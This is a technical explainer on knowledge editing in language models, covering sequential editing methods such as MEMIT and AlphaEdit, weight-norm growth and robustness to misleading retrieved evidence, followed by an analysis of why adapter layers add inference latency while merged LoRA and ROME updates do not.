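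This rule protects past keys through A, as AlphaEdit does. It also subtracts Δₜ₋₁kₜ, the change that earlier edits already make to the output for the new key. The bracket is the target value minus the current output, so an editor that measures its residual from the current weights makes this subtraction automatically if the target stays the same. In ordinary sequential editing the target changes, because the value search runs on the edited model. Liu and colleagues instead take their keys and targets from the original model.

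Exact equality requires that the keys and residuals stay fixed and that each layer have its own independent objective. MEMIT's usual procedure violates the second condition, since a change at layer 4 alters the keys at layer 5. Liu and colleagues tested this case with 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B.

| Method, with layers that affect each other | CounterFact success | zsRE success |
|---|---|---|
| One batch | 92.1% | 91.3% |
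| Sequential, targets from the original model | 89.7% | 88.8% |
| Sequential, targets from the current model | 93.8% | 98.3% |

Targets from the current model did best, even though they also break the first condition, so matching a batch is not always the best goal.

Batch equivalence is clearly the wrong goal when a fact changes twice. If one edit moves the Space Needle to Paris and a later one moves it to Rome, both edits have the same key. A batch-equivalent editor gives the two key-value pairs equal weight and fits the average of their values, as MEMIT did with the facts about John Smith. Removing the outdated pair from A and B would solve this, but only if a record of that pair had been kept.

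Rounding errors also affect the results. In single precision, recomputing the weights from A and B at every step matched the batch result exactly, with 91.3% success on CounterFact after 10,000 edits. Updating the weights recursively gave 88.2%, and updating the inverse recursively as well gave 81.2%.

### Linear, logarithmic and constant growth

Liu and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the Frobenius norm of W, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In these bounds, a is the greatest length of any key, b is the greatest length of any residual, α is a minimum for how strongly the keys use each direction on average, and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of C₀.

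| Update rule | Most that the norm can grow in t edits |
|---|---|
| Repeated MEMIT | b·t / (2√μ) |
| Past keys protected, as in AlphaEdit | (ab/α)(1 + log t) |
| Batch-equivalent | ab/α |

A model with a single weight shows where these rates come from. The weight starts at W = 0, C₀ = 1, and every edit has a key of 1 and a residual of 1. Repeated MEMIT adds 1/2 to W with each edit. If the rule also protects past keys, edit number t adds 1/(t + 1). Under the batch-equivalent rule, W reaches t/(t + 1) after t edits.

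| Edits | Repeated MEMIT | Past keys protected | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.02 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.20 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.79 | 1.00 |

This is a worst case for the first two rules. If their residual is relative to the current weight and stays at 1, the target moves away as fast as the weight approaches it. The batch-equivalent rule uses a residual relative to the original weight, so its target stays at 1.

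The bounds also assume that keys and residuals stay limited in size, which is no longer true once a model is close to collapse. Liu and colleagues point this out because some of the norms they measured exploded. When they ran MEMIT with protection for past keys, the norm rose steeply at around 6,000 edits, just as the model's scores fell sharply. The logarithmic bound therefore does not guarantee that a model edited this way avoids collapse.

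### 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B

The next table shows results for Qwen3-8B edited with the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, one edit per step. Success and generality require the new object to be the model's top prediction. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Test set | Edits | Success | Generality | Locality | MMLU | Norm of W, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% | 170 |
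| | 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% | 193 |
| | 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% | 212 |
| zsRE | 1,000 | 94.8% | 89.1% | 38.2% | 73.5% | 168 |
| | 10,000 | 90.9% | 84.5% | 37.2% | 70.5% | 208 |

There is no collapse. The norm at layer 4 was still rising at the end, but by 3 per thousand edits instead of the earlier 7, as expected if it is leveling off. The two-point drop in MMLU may mean little. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions, so the drop would be four questions.

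Liu and colleagues define locality as keeping the original answer, but their results only make sense if the score counts how often the model's top prediction is the true object. A locality of 8.8% therefore does not mean that the edits ruined nine in ten neighbouring facts. GRACE and SERAC, which store edits outside the original weights, reach just 21.6% on Llama-3 in the same test. SERAC's edits all failed, so its score should be close to that of the unedited model.

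Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored 20.8% on Llama-3, less than a percentage point below SERAC, and 11.9% on GPT-J, where SERAC scored 12.5%. Liu and colleagues don't report the unedited score for Qwen3-8B, so the damage from its first 1,000 edits is unknown. The model's locality fell by about a fifth between 1,000 and 10,000 edits.

The generality score of 49.0% is a more serious weakness, because the new fact fails on about half of the paraphrases. But the score was already only 54.4% after 1,000 edits, so most of this weakness was there long before the edits accumulated.

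### Weak directions in the representation

Ren and colleagues explain the damage through the vectors that a layer produces. They recorded these vectors for 100,000 texts and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which they vary, from strongest to weakest. In a direction with singular value σ, the typical size of the variation over n texts is σ/√n. If an edit shifts the output by c in that direction, the relative change is

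R = √n · |c| / σ

A shift of 0.01 is a thousandth of the normal variation in a direction where outputs typically vary by 10, but ten times the normal variation in one where they vary by 0.001. Ren and colleagues argue that later layers depend on the geometry of these output vectors, so a shift that far exceeds the normal variation in weak directions can spread damage through the model. If successive edits push in the same direction, R grows in proportion to the number of edits.

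Their theorem that weak directions suffer most follows almost immediately from the definition of R. The substance lies in three assumptions:

- Some directions carry very little variation. At layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is 194 and the smallest is about 0.000003.
- One edit is small enough for a linear approximation.
- The directions themselves stay roughly fixed during a short run of edits.

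The measurements only partly support the first assumption. The effective rank at that layer is 3,249 out of 4,096, so the model uses most directions fairly well. The third assumption fails in long sequences of edits, where the weak directions drift quickly. Ren and colleagues argue that this makes the real damage worse than their theory predicts, and they call the framework a falsifiable hypothesis.

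As R rose during sequential editing, reliability fell for both ROME (rank correlation −0.86) and MEMIT (−0.96). This is weak evidence that the rise in R caused the fall in reliability, since both would change with the number of edits anyway. AlphaEdit showed no clear relationship between the two.

A bigger problem is that R does not separate harmless edits from harmful ones. After a single edit to the DeepSeek model, R exceeded 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions at most of the layers measured, whether the editor was ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Yet ten ROME edits lowered that model's scores on the mathematics benchmarks by less than three points. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average shift at layer 30 was 9.00 for all three editors, although ROME fails on that model within 50 edits and AlphaEdit still works after more than 1,000.

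Spectral accounts are based on the singular values of W or of the updates. PRUNE limits the condition number of W, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, to protect stored knowledge. AdaEdit discards the parts of an update that have small singular values. Both methods trim an update after another editor has computed it, which makes the update smaller but doesn't add the missing information about past edits. Liu and colleagues prove that the underlying editor's bound on weight growth still holds after trimming. In their tests on Llama-3, trimming postponed the collapse by only a few hundred edits.

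The batch-equivalent results also limit how much the geometric explanation can account for. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score stayed almost intact after 10,000 localised weight changes, so such changes do not inevitably destroy a model as they accumulate.

### Normalising each update

Recent editors that last for tens of thousands of edits take another route. Ma and colleagues noticed that UltraEdit and RLEdit share a step they call lifelong normalisation. For each edit, these editors form a vector z from the layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. They then standardise every entry:

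z′ = (z − m) / s

Here m and s are the running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. UltraEdit then computes the weight update by solving a least-squares problem with a penalty on large changes. RLEdit does the same, but applies an extra network first.

Ma and colleagues ran 20,000 edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without this step, and performance collapsed without it. They also found that the second half of the sequence went better after the first half than when the first half was skipped. One would expect the opposite if every edit used up some of the model's capacity.

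They attribute this to early edits serving as extra samples, which help the editor estimate m and s more accurately and scale later updates better. They prove that, under certain conditions, the updates stay bounded and become nearly orthogonal, so they interfere less with each other. One condition is that the distribution of gradients drifts less and less over time. This requires small updates, which the normalisation is supposed to provide, so by their reasoning the process forms a loop that sustains itself once it starts. StableEdit tries to start the loop sooner with a set of warm-up edits.

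The stability may depend on how many edits are made in each step. Ma and colleagues made their 20,000 edits in 200 steps of 100. When Liu and colleagues ran RLEdit on Llama-3 one fact at a time, its success rate on CounterFact was 88.0% after 300 edits and zero after 6,000. A method that remains stable over a long sequence can still show surface compliance, which Gu and colleagues reported for both UltraEdit and RLEdit.

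### Judging retrieved documents

A model can keep its general knowledge through 1,000 edits and still become worse at deciding which documents to believe. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* tests this on facts that nobody edited. Its author, Atul Anand, took 174 facts that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct knew confidently and showed the model passages about them. Some passages agreed with the model's memory, some presented a different answer as a genuine update, and others made a false claim, with or without an appeal to authority. Anand measured how strongly the model preferred the different answer to the remembered one:

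M = log P(different answer) − log P(remembered answer)

He compared M before and after 1,000 CounterFact edits to facts about other subjects. MEMIT made them in batches of 100, and a LoRA editor with cautious settings made them one at a time. As a control, he added random noise of the same size as the LoRA editor's weight changes.

The average of M was a poor summary because increases and decreases cancelled out. The spread of M across facts was more informative. For false passages, it fell by more than a third with both editors, which means the model was treating different cases more alike. To see whether this caused mistakes, Anand ranked the model's decisions by confidence and computed the average error rate as the model answered more and more of them. A rise in this selective error means confidence has become a worse guide to when the model is right.

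| After 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of M, relative to before | Rise in selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.75% | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise of equal size | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |

MMLU was unchanged after the LoRA edits and slightly lower after MEMIT. The LoRA edits still damaged the model, nearly tripling its perplexity. To check whether general damage explains the result, Anand increased the random noise until perplexity reached 25.97. The selective error then rose by 0.088, less than with either editor, even though MMLU had dropped to 37.25%. General damage can therefore produce much of this harm, but only with a larger drop in MMLU than either editor caused.

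The model mostly became less likely to accept claims after the LoRA edits and more likely to accept them after the MEMIT edits, but its judgement worsened by about the same amount in both cases.

Anand also tested ordinary answers with a retriever that returned one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document for every question. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. This is a stress test, because real searches seldom return documents that conflict so evenly. The effect also appeared with LoRA on Mistral-7B, but its size varied more than threefold when only the order of the edits changed.

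Other combinations caused more severe damage. AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B and MEMIT on Mistral-7B both reduced MMLU accuracy to chance level after 1,000 edits. Anand used the published settings, except that he estimated the original keys from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, which may have weakened the protection that both methods rely on. Edit success stayed at 100% in these runs and locality looked normal, so the standard editing scores did not reveal the damage.

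## Why adapter layers lengthen inference time

Unlike ROME and MEMIT, adapter layers add new operations to a model. These operations make up only a few percent of the model's arithmetic, but in a 2021 test they made a model up to 30% slower.

### The bottleneck adapter

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, introduced the standard adapter for transformers. They wanted one model to serve many tasks without storing a full fine-tuned copy for each. Their method freezes the pretrained weights and trains small networks that sit between them:

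adapter(h) = h + W_up σ( W_down h )

Here h is the output of attention or of the MLP layer, a vector with d entries. W_down shrinks it to m entries (the bottleneck), the nonlinearity σ acts on those, and W_up expands the result back to d entries. Each transformer layer has two adapters, one after attention and one after the MLP, and each runs before the model adds the result to the running sum.

An adapter has 2md + d + m parameters, including bias terms. With d = 1,024 and m = 64, it has 132,160, compared with about 8.4 million in the MLP layer next to it. Both matrices start close to zero, so at the beginning of training the adapter adds almost nothing to h. Houlsby and colleagues found that training could fail if the adapters started too far from this state.

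A BERT model with adapters averaged 80.0 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 80.4 after full fine-tuning. Adapters required training 3.6% as many parameters per task.

### Why no fixed matrix can replace it

Without σ, the adapter would be the same as multiplying by the matrix I + W_up W_down. The matrix in front of it, such as the W of an MLP layer, could then absorb it:

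W′ = (I + W_up W_down) W

W′ has the same shape as W, so one multiplication in advance would remove the adapter from every later pass.

The nonlinearity rules this out. Suppose h has a single entry, both adapter matrices are 1, and σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Then

adapter(1) = 1 + 1 = 2

adapter(−1) = −1 + 0 = −1

The model has to compute an adapter on every pass because the adapter's nonlinearity prevents it from being merged into the existing weights. For example, if an adapter multiplies positive inputs by 2 and negative ones by 1, no fixed matrix can replace it, since a matrix that turns 1 into 2 must also turn −1 into −2. With 64 entries in the bottleneck, each of which can be on or off, the adapter can act as up to 2⁶⁴ different matrices, depending on the input. LoRA has no nonlinearity, so its changes can be merged into the existing weights.

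The nonlinearity doesn't seem to improve accuracy much in return. Gowda, Song and colleagues (2025) added a ReLU to one of their own adapter designs in *FLoRA* and saw no clear benefit. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared bottleneck adapters with LoRA modules of about the same size, and the adapters achieved 79% of LoRA's improvement, though brain encoding is a rather specialised task.

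An adapter's position also affects inference time. An adapter that ran beside the MLP layer, with the same input and nonlinearity, could be merged into it by appending the rows of W_down to U and the columns of W_up to W. The MLP layer would become slightly wider, with no extra sequential steps. Houlsby and colleagues' adapter can't be merged this way because it comes after the MLP layer.

### Small operations in a long chain

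Most language models run on GPUs, which can perform thousands of calculations at once as long as those calculations don't depend on each other. An adapter applies W_down to the preceding layer's output, then σ, then W_up. Each step needs the result of the one before it, and the next layer can't start until all three have finished.

*AdapterDrop* (Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues, 2020) separates the delay caused by running adapters in sequence from the time their computation takes. The experiment applied five adapters to the same hidden state, either one after another or in parallel. For a single text of 100 tokens, the sequential version ran at about three-quarters of the speed of the parallel one on both GPUs tested. With 16 texts at once, the sequential version was faster, by 17% on one GPU and 80% on the other. Small inputs leave part of the GPU idle, and the parallel version can use that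 spare capacity, but larger inputs leave none.

Each operation also takes a fixed amount of time to start, because a matrix multiplication or an addition typically runs as a separate small GPU program, called a kernel, which the CPU has to launch. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed this for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generating one token at a time. On an H100, a fast data-centre GPU, launching a kernel took about 30 microseconds and running it only about 10. On the slower L4, running it took about 200 microseconds, so the launch time hardly mattered.

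According to *TaxBreak* (2026), kernel launch overhead grows in proportion to the number of kernels. An adapter needs about four: two matrix multiplications, the nonlinearity and the addition of h. At 30 µs each, the launches alone would take 120 µs, however small the matrices are.

Software can avoid much of this. A CUDA graph records a sequence of kernels once and then launches them all together. *Foundry* (2026) describes CUDA graphs as a de facto standard for running language models. In the Qwen test, they cut the time per token from 14.83 to 11.78 ms on the H100, but only from 64.48 to 62.50 ms on the L4.

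Every kernel has to start up, read its input from memory and write its output back. Tran and Yu (2026) measured this overhead in *EpiLoRA* for LoRA modules that run separately from the model's own weights. On an H100, the two small multiplications for one weight matrix took about 13 µs, although reading their weights takes only about 1 µs.

Making a separate adapter module smaller saves little time. In *Signs Beat Floats* (2026), Llama-2-7B with separate LoRA modules took 32.7 ms to process a 56-token prompt at rank 1 and 33.5 ms at rank 16, although the rank-16 modules had 16 times as many parameters.

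Adapters add a further delay in models too large to fit on one GPU. A common solution for such models is to give each GPU a slice of every matrix. After attention, and again after the MLP layer, the GPUs add up their partial results in an exchange called AllReduce, and none can continue until it is complete. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), who introduced LoRA, point out that the extra depth of adapters requires more of these exchanges. Slicing the adapters in the same way raises the number per transformer layer from two to four.

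The alternative, which Hu and colleagues mention as an exception, is to keep a full copy of every adapter on each GPU. The copies seem to need little memory, since the larger set of adapters they trained for GPT-3 had 40.1 million parameters, in a model with 175 billion. But each GPU would then compute every adapter in full, so using more GPUs would speed up only the rest of the model.

### GPT-2 medium in 2021

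Hu and colleagues timed a single pass through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, on a Quadro RTX 8000 GPU. They tested Houlsby and colleagues' design and a later one with a single adapter per layer, after the MLP. The table gives averages over 100 trials. Batch size is the number of texts the model processes together.

| | Batch 1, 128 tokens | Batch 16, 256 tokens | Batch 32, 512 tokens |
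|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the adapters | 11 million | 11 million | 0.5 million |
| No adapters | 19.8 ms | 338.0 ms | 1,449.4 ms |
| One adapter per layer | 23.9 ms (+20.7%) | 354.8 ms (+5.0%) | 1,482.0 ms (+2.2%) |
| Two adapters per layer | 25.8 ms (+30.3%) | 366.3 ms (+8.4%) | 1,492.2 ms (+3.0%) |

The 11 million added parameters are about 3% of the model. If inference time grew in proportion to parameter count, they would add 0.6 ms to a 19.8 ms pass. The measured increase with two adapters per layer was 6.0 ms, ten times as much.

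The 6.0 ms slowdown is 0.125 ms for each of the 48 adapters, or about 31 µs per kernel with four kernels per adapter. That is almost exactly the launch time in the Qwen test. The match must be partly luck, since the hardware and software were different, but it suggests that most of the slowdown was launch overhead rather than arithmetic. If so, CUDA graphs would remove a good part of it today.

Inference time also depended on the number of adapters when their total size stayed the same. The two designs each had 11 million adapter parameters, but at batch size 1 the one with twice as many adapters took 1.9 ms longer. Hu and colleagues report a spread of 2 to 3 ms at this batch size. If that is the variation between single passes, averages over 100 trials are precise enough to distinguish these differences from noise.

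The first two columns are the fairer test of whether the slowdown shrinks when the GPU has enough work. The slowdown falls from 30.3% to 8.4% between them. The added time grows from 6.0 to 28.3 ms, but the percentage falls because the rest of the model slows down more. People often cite the first and last columns instead, where the slowdown falls from 30% to 3%, but the adapters in the last column were also more than 20 times smaller.

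In the last column, small adapters added 2% to 3% to the model's inference time even in a large batch, although they contained only 0.14% of its parameters. The likely reason is memory traffic. The hidden states of 32 texts with 512 tokens each take up 67 megabytes in 32-bit precision, and an adapter has to read or write that much data about five times. Narrowing the adapter's bottleneck reduces the arithmetic but does not reduce this traffic.

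In an appendix, Hu and colleagues varied the batch size, text length and bottleneck width separately. Larger batches and longer texts reduced the relative slowdown, which exceeded 30% only for short texts in small batches. Small batches are common in practice because a service that answers users immediately often processes one request at a time.

### AdapterDrop

Before Hu and colleagues' test, Rücklé and colleagues measured the speed of adapters in a BERT-sized model, on a V100 and an older Titan X GPU. They noted that earlier work had looked only at how few parameters adapters need. With batches of 16 or more, models with adapters ran inference at 92% to 96% of the speed of fully fine-tuned ones, which agrees fairly well with the middle column of the table above. Using one adapter per layer instead of two changed this by at most two percentage points. Training steps, however, were up to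 60% faster with adapters, because most weights stay frozen.

AdapterDrop removes the adapters from the lowest layers, where they contribute least. A model trained without adapters in the first five of its twelve layers kept 97.1% of its performance on GLUE. A more flexible version, trained to work with any number of missing adapters, kept 95.4%. A model trained with adapters only in the last layer kept 92.5%.

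The paper reports that when a model performs several tasks on the same text, such as judging both its sentiment and its topic, removing the adapters from the first five layers cuts inference time by 21% for two tasks and 42% for sixteen. Without adapters, those layers compute the same thing for every task, so the model needs to run them only once. Skipping the adapters' own computation can't explain the reduction, because all the adapters together slow inference by only about 5%. For a single task, removing five-twelfths of the adapters should recover about five-twelfths of that slowdown, or roughly 2% of the running time.

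Adapters can even be faster than separate fine-tuned models when a text must be processed for several tasks. On the V100, one model with sixteen sets of adapters handled a single text almost three times as fast as sixteen fine-tuned models running in turn. The shared model can process sixteen copies of the text as one batch, using GPU capacity that would otherwise be idle. With batches of 16 or more texts, the advantage shrank to between 5% and 20%.

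Using one adapter per layer is a simpler way to save time, and it doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. The two designs had the same average score of 85.74 over eleven tasks in *Adapters* (Poth, Sterz and colleagues, 2023), which describes a software library for such modules.

### Timings on newer GPUs

Bottleneck adapters have largely fallen out of use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them as "rarely used" and gives their added latency as a drawback. Recent timings mostly measure LoRA modules that run separately from the model's own weights, for instance because different users of one model need different modules. These timings are still relevant to adapters because separate LoRA modules also add small multiplications.

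*zFLoRA* (Gowda, Song and colleagues, 2025) timed such modules on an H100 with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The tests attached a module to every weight matrix in the transformer layers of three Llama models and processed one request at a time. The time to the first token covers reading the prompt, and each later token requires another pass through the model. The table shows the times without and with the modules for the smallest and largest models.

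| Model | Prompt length | Time to first token | Time per later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 8.7 → 22.5 ms | 2.44 → 3.87 ms |
| | 8,192 tokens | 64.8 → 111.1 ms | 2.63 → 3.91 ms |
| 8 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 22.8 → 37.4 ms | 7.52 → 10.06 ms |
| | 8,192 tokens | 267.5 → 353.9 ms | 7.93 → 10.50 ms |

The modules increased the parameter count by 2.25% in the small model and 1.04% in the large one, but each token after the first took 32% to 59% longer. A long prompt reduced the relative delay before the first token, but the delay was still 32% in the large model with 8,192 tokens, much more than the 2021 results would suggest.

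These percentages don't apply directly to bottleneck adapters, because attaching a module to every matrix creates more small operations per layer than adding two adapters does. As a rough estimate, if each adapter took the 13 µs that Tran and Yu measured for a pair of small multiplications, two adapters in each of the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model would add 0.83 ms per token, or 11%.

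The true figure would probably be higher, because the estimate leaves out the nonlinearity and the addition of h, which involve almost no arithmetic but still take time. When Gowda and colleagues added the ReLU in their *FLoRA* experiments, the time per token in a 1-billion-parameter model rose from 8.4 to 8.9 ms.

Adapters increase latency by a larger percentage when the base model's weights are stored at lower precision. Many services now store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which speeds up the base model's large multiplications but not the adapter's small ones. In Tran and Yu's tests on part of a Blackwell GPU, the generation after the H100, one LoRA module per matrix added 16% to the latency of an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights. It added 26% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights.

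The EpiLoRA system hides most of this delay by running a module's first multiplication while the GPU is still reading the large weight matrix. On an H100, this cut the delay per layer from 53 to 12 µs. A bottleneck adapter can't benefit in the same way, since its first multiplication needs the finished output of that large matrix.

### When the slowdown is negligible

The slowdown matters least when a model processes many texts together and nobody is waiting for a particular answer. Judging by the 2020 and 2021 measurements, a bottleneck adapter would add between 2% and 8% to the time it takes to classify a large archive overnight in batches of 16 or more. The slowdown also matters less on slower GPUs like the L4, where running each kernel of the base model takes much longer than launching it.

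When a fast GPU generates text for one user, each pass produces a single token, so every adapter adds its fixed delay to every token. If the adapters add an estimated 0.83 ms per token, a 500-token answer from the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 4.2 seconds instead of 3.8. Most readers of a streamed answer wouldn't notice the difference, but the provider would need the GPU for 11% longer per answer.

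## Why merged low-rank updates leave inference time unchanged

A ROME edit avoids the delays of adapter layers because it adds no computation at inference. It changes the values in a weight matrix before the model runs, and the matrix keeps the same shape. A LoRA can work the same way, but only if its update is merged into the weights.

### One multiplication instead of four operations

During training, LoRA keeps W frozen and computes a second, much smaller path beside it. For an input x, the layer returns

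Wx + BAx

A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is the rank. Hu and colleagues start A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and the layer behaves exactly as before. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, which means that for every x

Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

After training, one can compute W + BA once, store it in place of W and discard the second path.

In the worked example from ROME's derivation, W is the identity, the column Λ is (0, 1.6) and the row is (0.25, 1). For the input x = (1, 1), with the update kept separate, Wx is (1, 1), the row times x is 1.25, and Λ times 1.25 is (0, 2), so the output is (1, 1) + (0, 2) = (1, 3). Merging the update into W gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6), which maps x to the same output in a single multiplication.

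A simple model of latency shows why nothing slows down. Patwari, Sirasao and Das (2025), in *Forecasting LLM Inference Performance via Hardware-Agnostic Analytical Modeling*, estimate the time for operations limited by memory traffic as

time = Σ (bytes moved / achieved bandwidth) + Σ launch time

Both sums run over the model's operations. Merging adds no operation, and the new matrix takes up as many bytes as the old one if it uses the same number format. The weights' values don't appear in the formula. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues listed LoRA and full fine-tuning in a single row of their GPT-2 medium timings.

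Merging the update leaves the time per token unchanged, but an answer takes longer to finish if the edited model keeps writing after it gives the new fact, as many edited models did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

Merging a rank-one change into W takes one multiplication and one addition per entry, about as much arithmetic as passing one token through that matrix.

### ROME as a LoRA of rank one

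ROME's update has exactly the form of a LoRA:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with B = Λ and A = (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

LoRA trains A and B on examples, while ROME computes them from its formula. LoRA also usually changes many matrices, typically at a rank between 16 and 128 according to Tran and Yu, while ROME makes a rank-one change to a single matrix.

A server could therefore run a ROME edit unmerged. Ax would be a single number measuring how closely the input matches the Space Needle's key, and the layer would add B, scaled by that number, to push its output towards "Paris". The answers would be the same apart from rounding, but the layer would need extra operations, which ROME avoids by merging its change into W.

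### Linearity and low rank

Inference time stays the same because the update is linear and can be merged into the existing weights. Its low rank only makes the change small to store and send.

GPT-J's down-projection matrix is 4,096 × 16,384, so it has 67,108,864 entries and takes up 134 megabytes in 16-bit precision. A rank-one change to it can be stored as 4,096 + 16,384 = 20,480 numbers, or about 41 kilobytes. A rank-r change needs r times as many numbers, so storing it this way saves no space once r reaches about 3,277.

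MEMIT's update is also a product of two matrices:

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹, with B = R and A = Kᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

In a MEMIT update Δ = BA, B has one column and A has one row for each fact. For 10,000 facts, the two factors would hold 205 million numbers, three times as many as W, so storing Δ as an ordinary matrix takes less space. Across the six layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J, these matrices hold 403 million numbers, or about 7% of the model. A batch that large can reach the full rank of 4,096, but at run time the change adds no more computation than a ROME edit.

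A bottleneck adapter is the opposite case. It is small, but its nonlinearity prevents merging.

| Change to GPT-J | Linear | Numbers to store | Extra operations per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME edit | Yes | 20,480 | None |
| LoRA of rank 16 on one down-projection matrix | Yes | 327,680 | None once merged |
| MEMIT batch of 10,000 facts, per layer | Yes | Up to 67 million | None |
| One bottleneck adapter, 64 entries wide | No | 528,448 | About four |

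According to Hu and colleagues, LoRA approaches full fine-tuning as its rank increases, while an adapter approaches an additional MLP as it widens. Full fine-tuning changes the weights freely and adds no layers.

LoRA can still save a lot of storage. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues applied LoRA with rank 4 to two kinds of attention matrix. The LoRA weights took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. Storing a hundred adapted versions would take about 354 gigabytes with LoRA and 35 terabytes as separate models.

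### Many updates on one server

Merging works well for a corrected fact that everyone should get, but badly when each customer has a different update, because every merged update needs its own copy of the model. *dLoRA* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama-2-7B at 13 gigabytes and a LoRA for a model of this size at 56 megabytes. A hundred merged copies would fill 1.3 terabytes, while one base model with a hundred separate LoRAs would need under 19 gigabytes.

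Separate copies also prevent the server from processing different customers' requests together. If the LoRAs stay unmerged, two requests x₁ and x₂ can share the expensive multiplication by W:

y₁ = Wx₁ + B₁A₁x₁

y₂ = Wx₂ + B₂A₂x₂

This flexibility increases latency. In the H100 timings by Gowda and colleagues, unmerged modules multiplied the time to the first token by 1.3 to 2.6 and the time per later token by 1.3 to 1.6.

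The delay arises because each module turns one operation into four: computing Wx, computing Ax, multiplying Ax by B, and adding the result to Wx. The last two have to wait for earlier results, so these small operations add the same kinds of launch and waiting time as adapter layers. In Wu and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, computing BAx took 38.9% as long as computing Wx, although the rank was only 8.

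### zFLoRA

Gowda and colleagues designed zFLoRA to remove the separate operations. A GPU takes almost no longer to multiply by a slightly larger matrix, so one can stack A underneath W and get both results at once:

[W ; A] x = [Wx ; Ax]

In a simulation of a single layer, this step alone still left a significant delay, because multiplying by B and adding the result remained separate operations. zFLoRA therefore attaches A and B to different matrices. A adds r rows to one matrix, and the r numbers they produce become extra entries in the hidden state. B adds r columns to the matrices that next multiply the hidden state, so that multiplication includes B's contribution. The model widens the hidden state once, before the first layer, and narrows it after the last.

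With zFLoRA modules and a 512-token prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model took 23.0 ms to produce the first token and 7.60 ms for each later token, compared with 22.8 ms and 7.52 ms without the modules. Accuracy was close to LoRA's. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, zFLoRA averaged 75.9% on eight commonsense tests, compared with 76.0% for LoRA, and 62.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 60.9%. An ordinary LoRA pairs its matrices A and B on the same weight matrix, so zFLoRA modules need their own training.

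zFLoRA does not solve the problem of serving many customers at once, because it can't batch requests that need different modules. It is better suited to a device that runs one task at a time but changes tasks often. On a Samsung Galaxy S25+, ordinary LoRA modules raised the time to the first token of a 1-billion-parameter model from 65.5 to 218.2 ms, and zFLoRA's fused weights needed only 72.1. However, the phone's software could not yet swap part of a model's weights efficiently. The version that worked around this by passing in the module's weights as inputs took 251.2 ms, longer than LoRA.

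Tran and Yu's EpiLoRA, which is meant for servers with many customers, keeps ordinary LoRA modules and hides most of the delay they add. With 32 customers' modules, it processed 5% to 9% more requests than vLLM on seven of nine GPU-model combinations.

### Switching between merged and unmerged serving

Wu and colleagues' dLoRA system switches between merged and unmerged modes based on the waiting requests. In unmerged mode, it finds the LoRA with the most waiting requests and divides that number by the size of the batch it would otherwise run in order of arrival. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, dLoRA merges that LoRA and serves only its requests. It returns to unmerged mode when the ratio falls below a second threshold.

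Each switch requires computing BA and adding it to W or subtracting it, so switching is worthwhile only if the new mode lasts. In Wu and colleagues' example, a switch takes 100 ms, a merged pass 50 ms and an unmerged pass 100 ms. Three passes take 300 ms unmerged or 250 ms with a switch to merged mode, and for two passes the times are equal. The length of a run of similar requests isn't known in advance, so dLoRA adjusts its thresholds based on which mode would have been faster in the recent past. A credit system prevents a popular LoRA from delaying the others indefinitely.

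The test that best isolates the effect of switching used eight LoRAs for Llama-2-7B on one A800 data-centre GPU. Average latency was up to 3.9 times lower than with merged-only serving when requests were spread over many LoRAs, and up to 2.4 times lower than with unmerged-only serving when a few LoRAs dominated. The paper also reports up to 57.9 times the throughput of vLLM, but vLLM ran every LoRA as a separate full model in that comparison.

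Most factual corrections can go into the shared weights because they apply to every user. If the Space Needle moved to Paris, for example, everyone should get the new answer. Updates still add inference time when they have to stay separate from the shared weights, either because only some users should see a fact or because an editor such as MELO switches LoRA modules on and off depending on the input.

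### Undoing a merged edit

Merging also makes an edit harder to undo. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers the original W, but this requires having kept B and A. The documentation for PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and similar methods, describes one merging function that discards the two matrices and another that keeps them so that a user can unmerge later.

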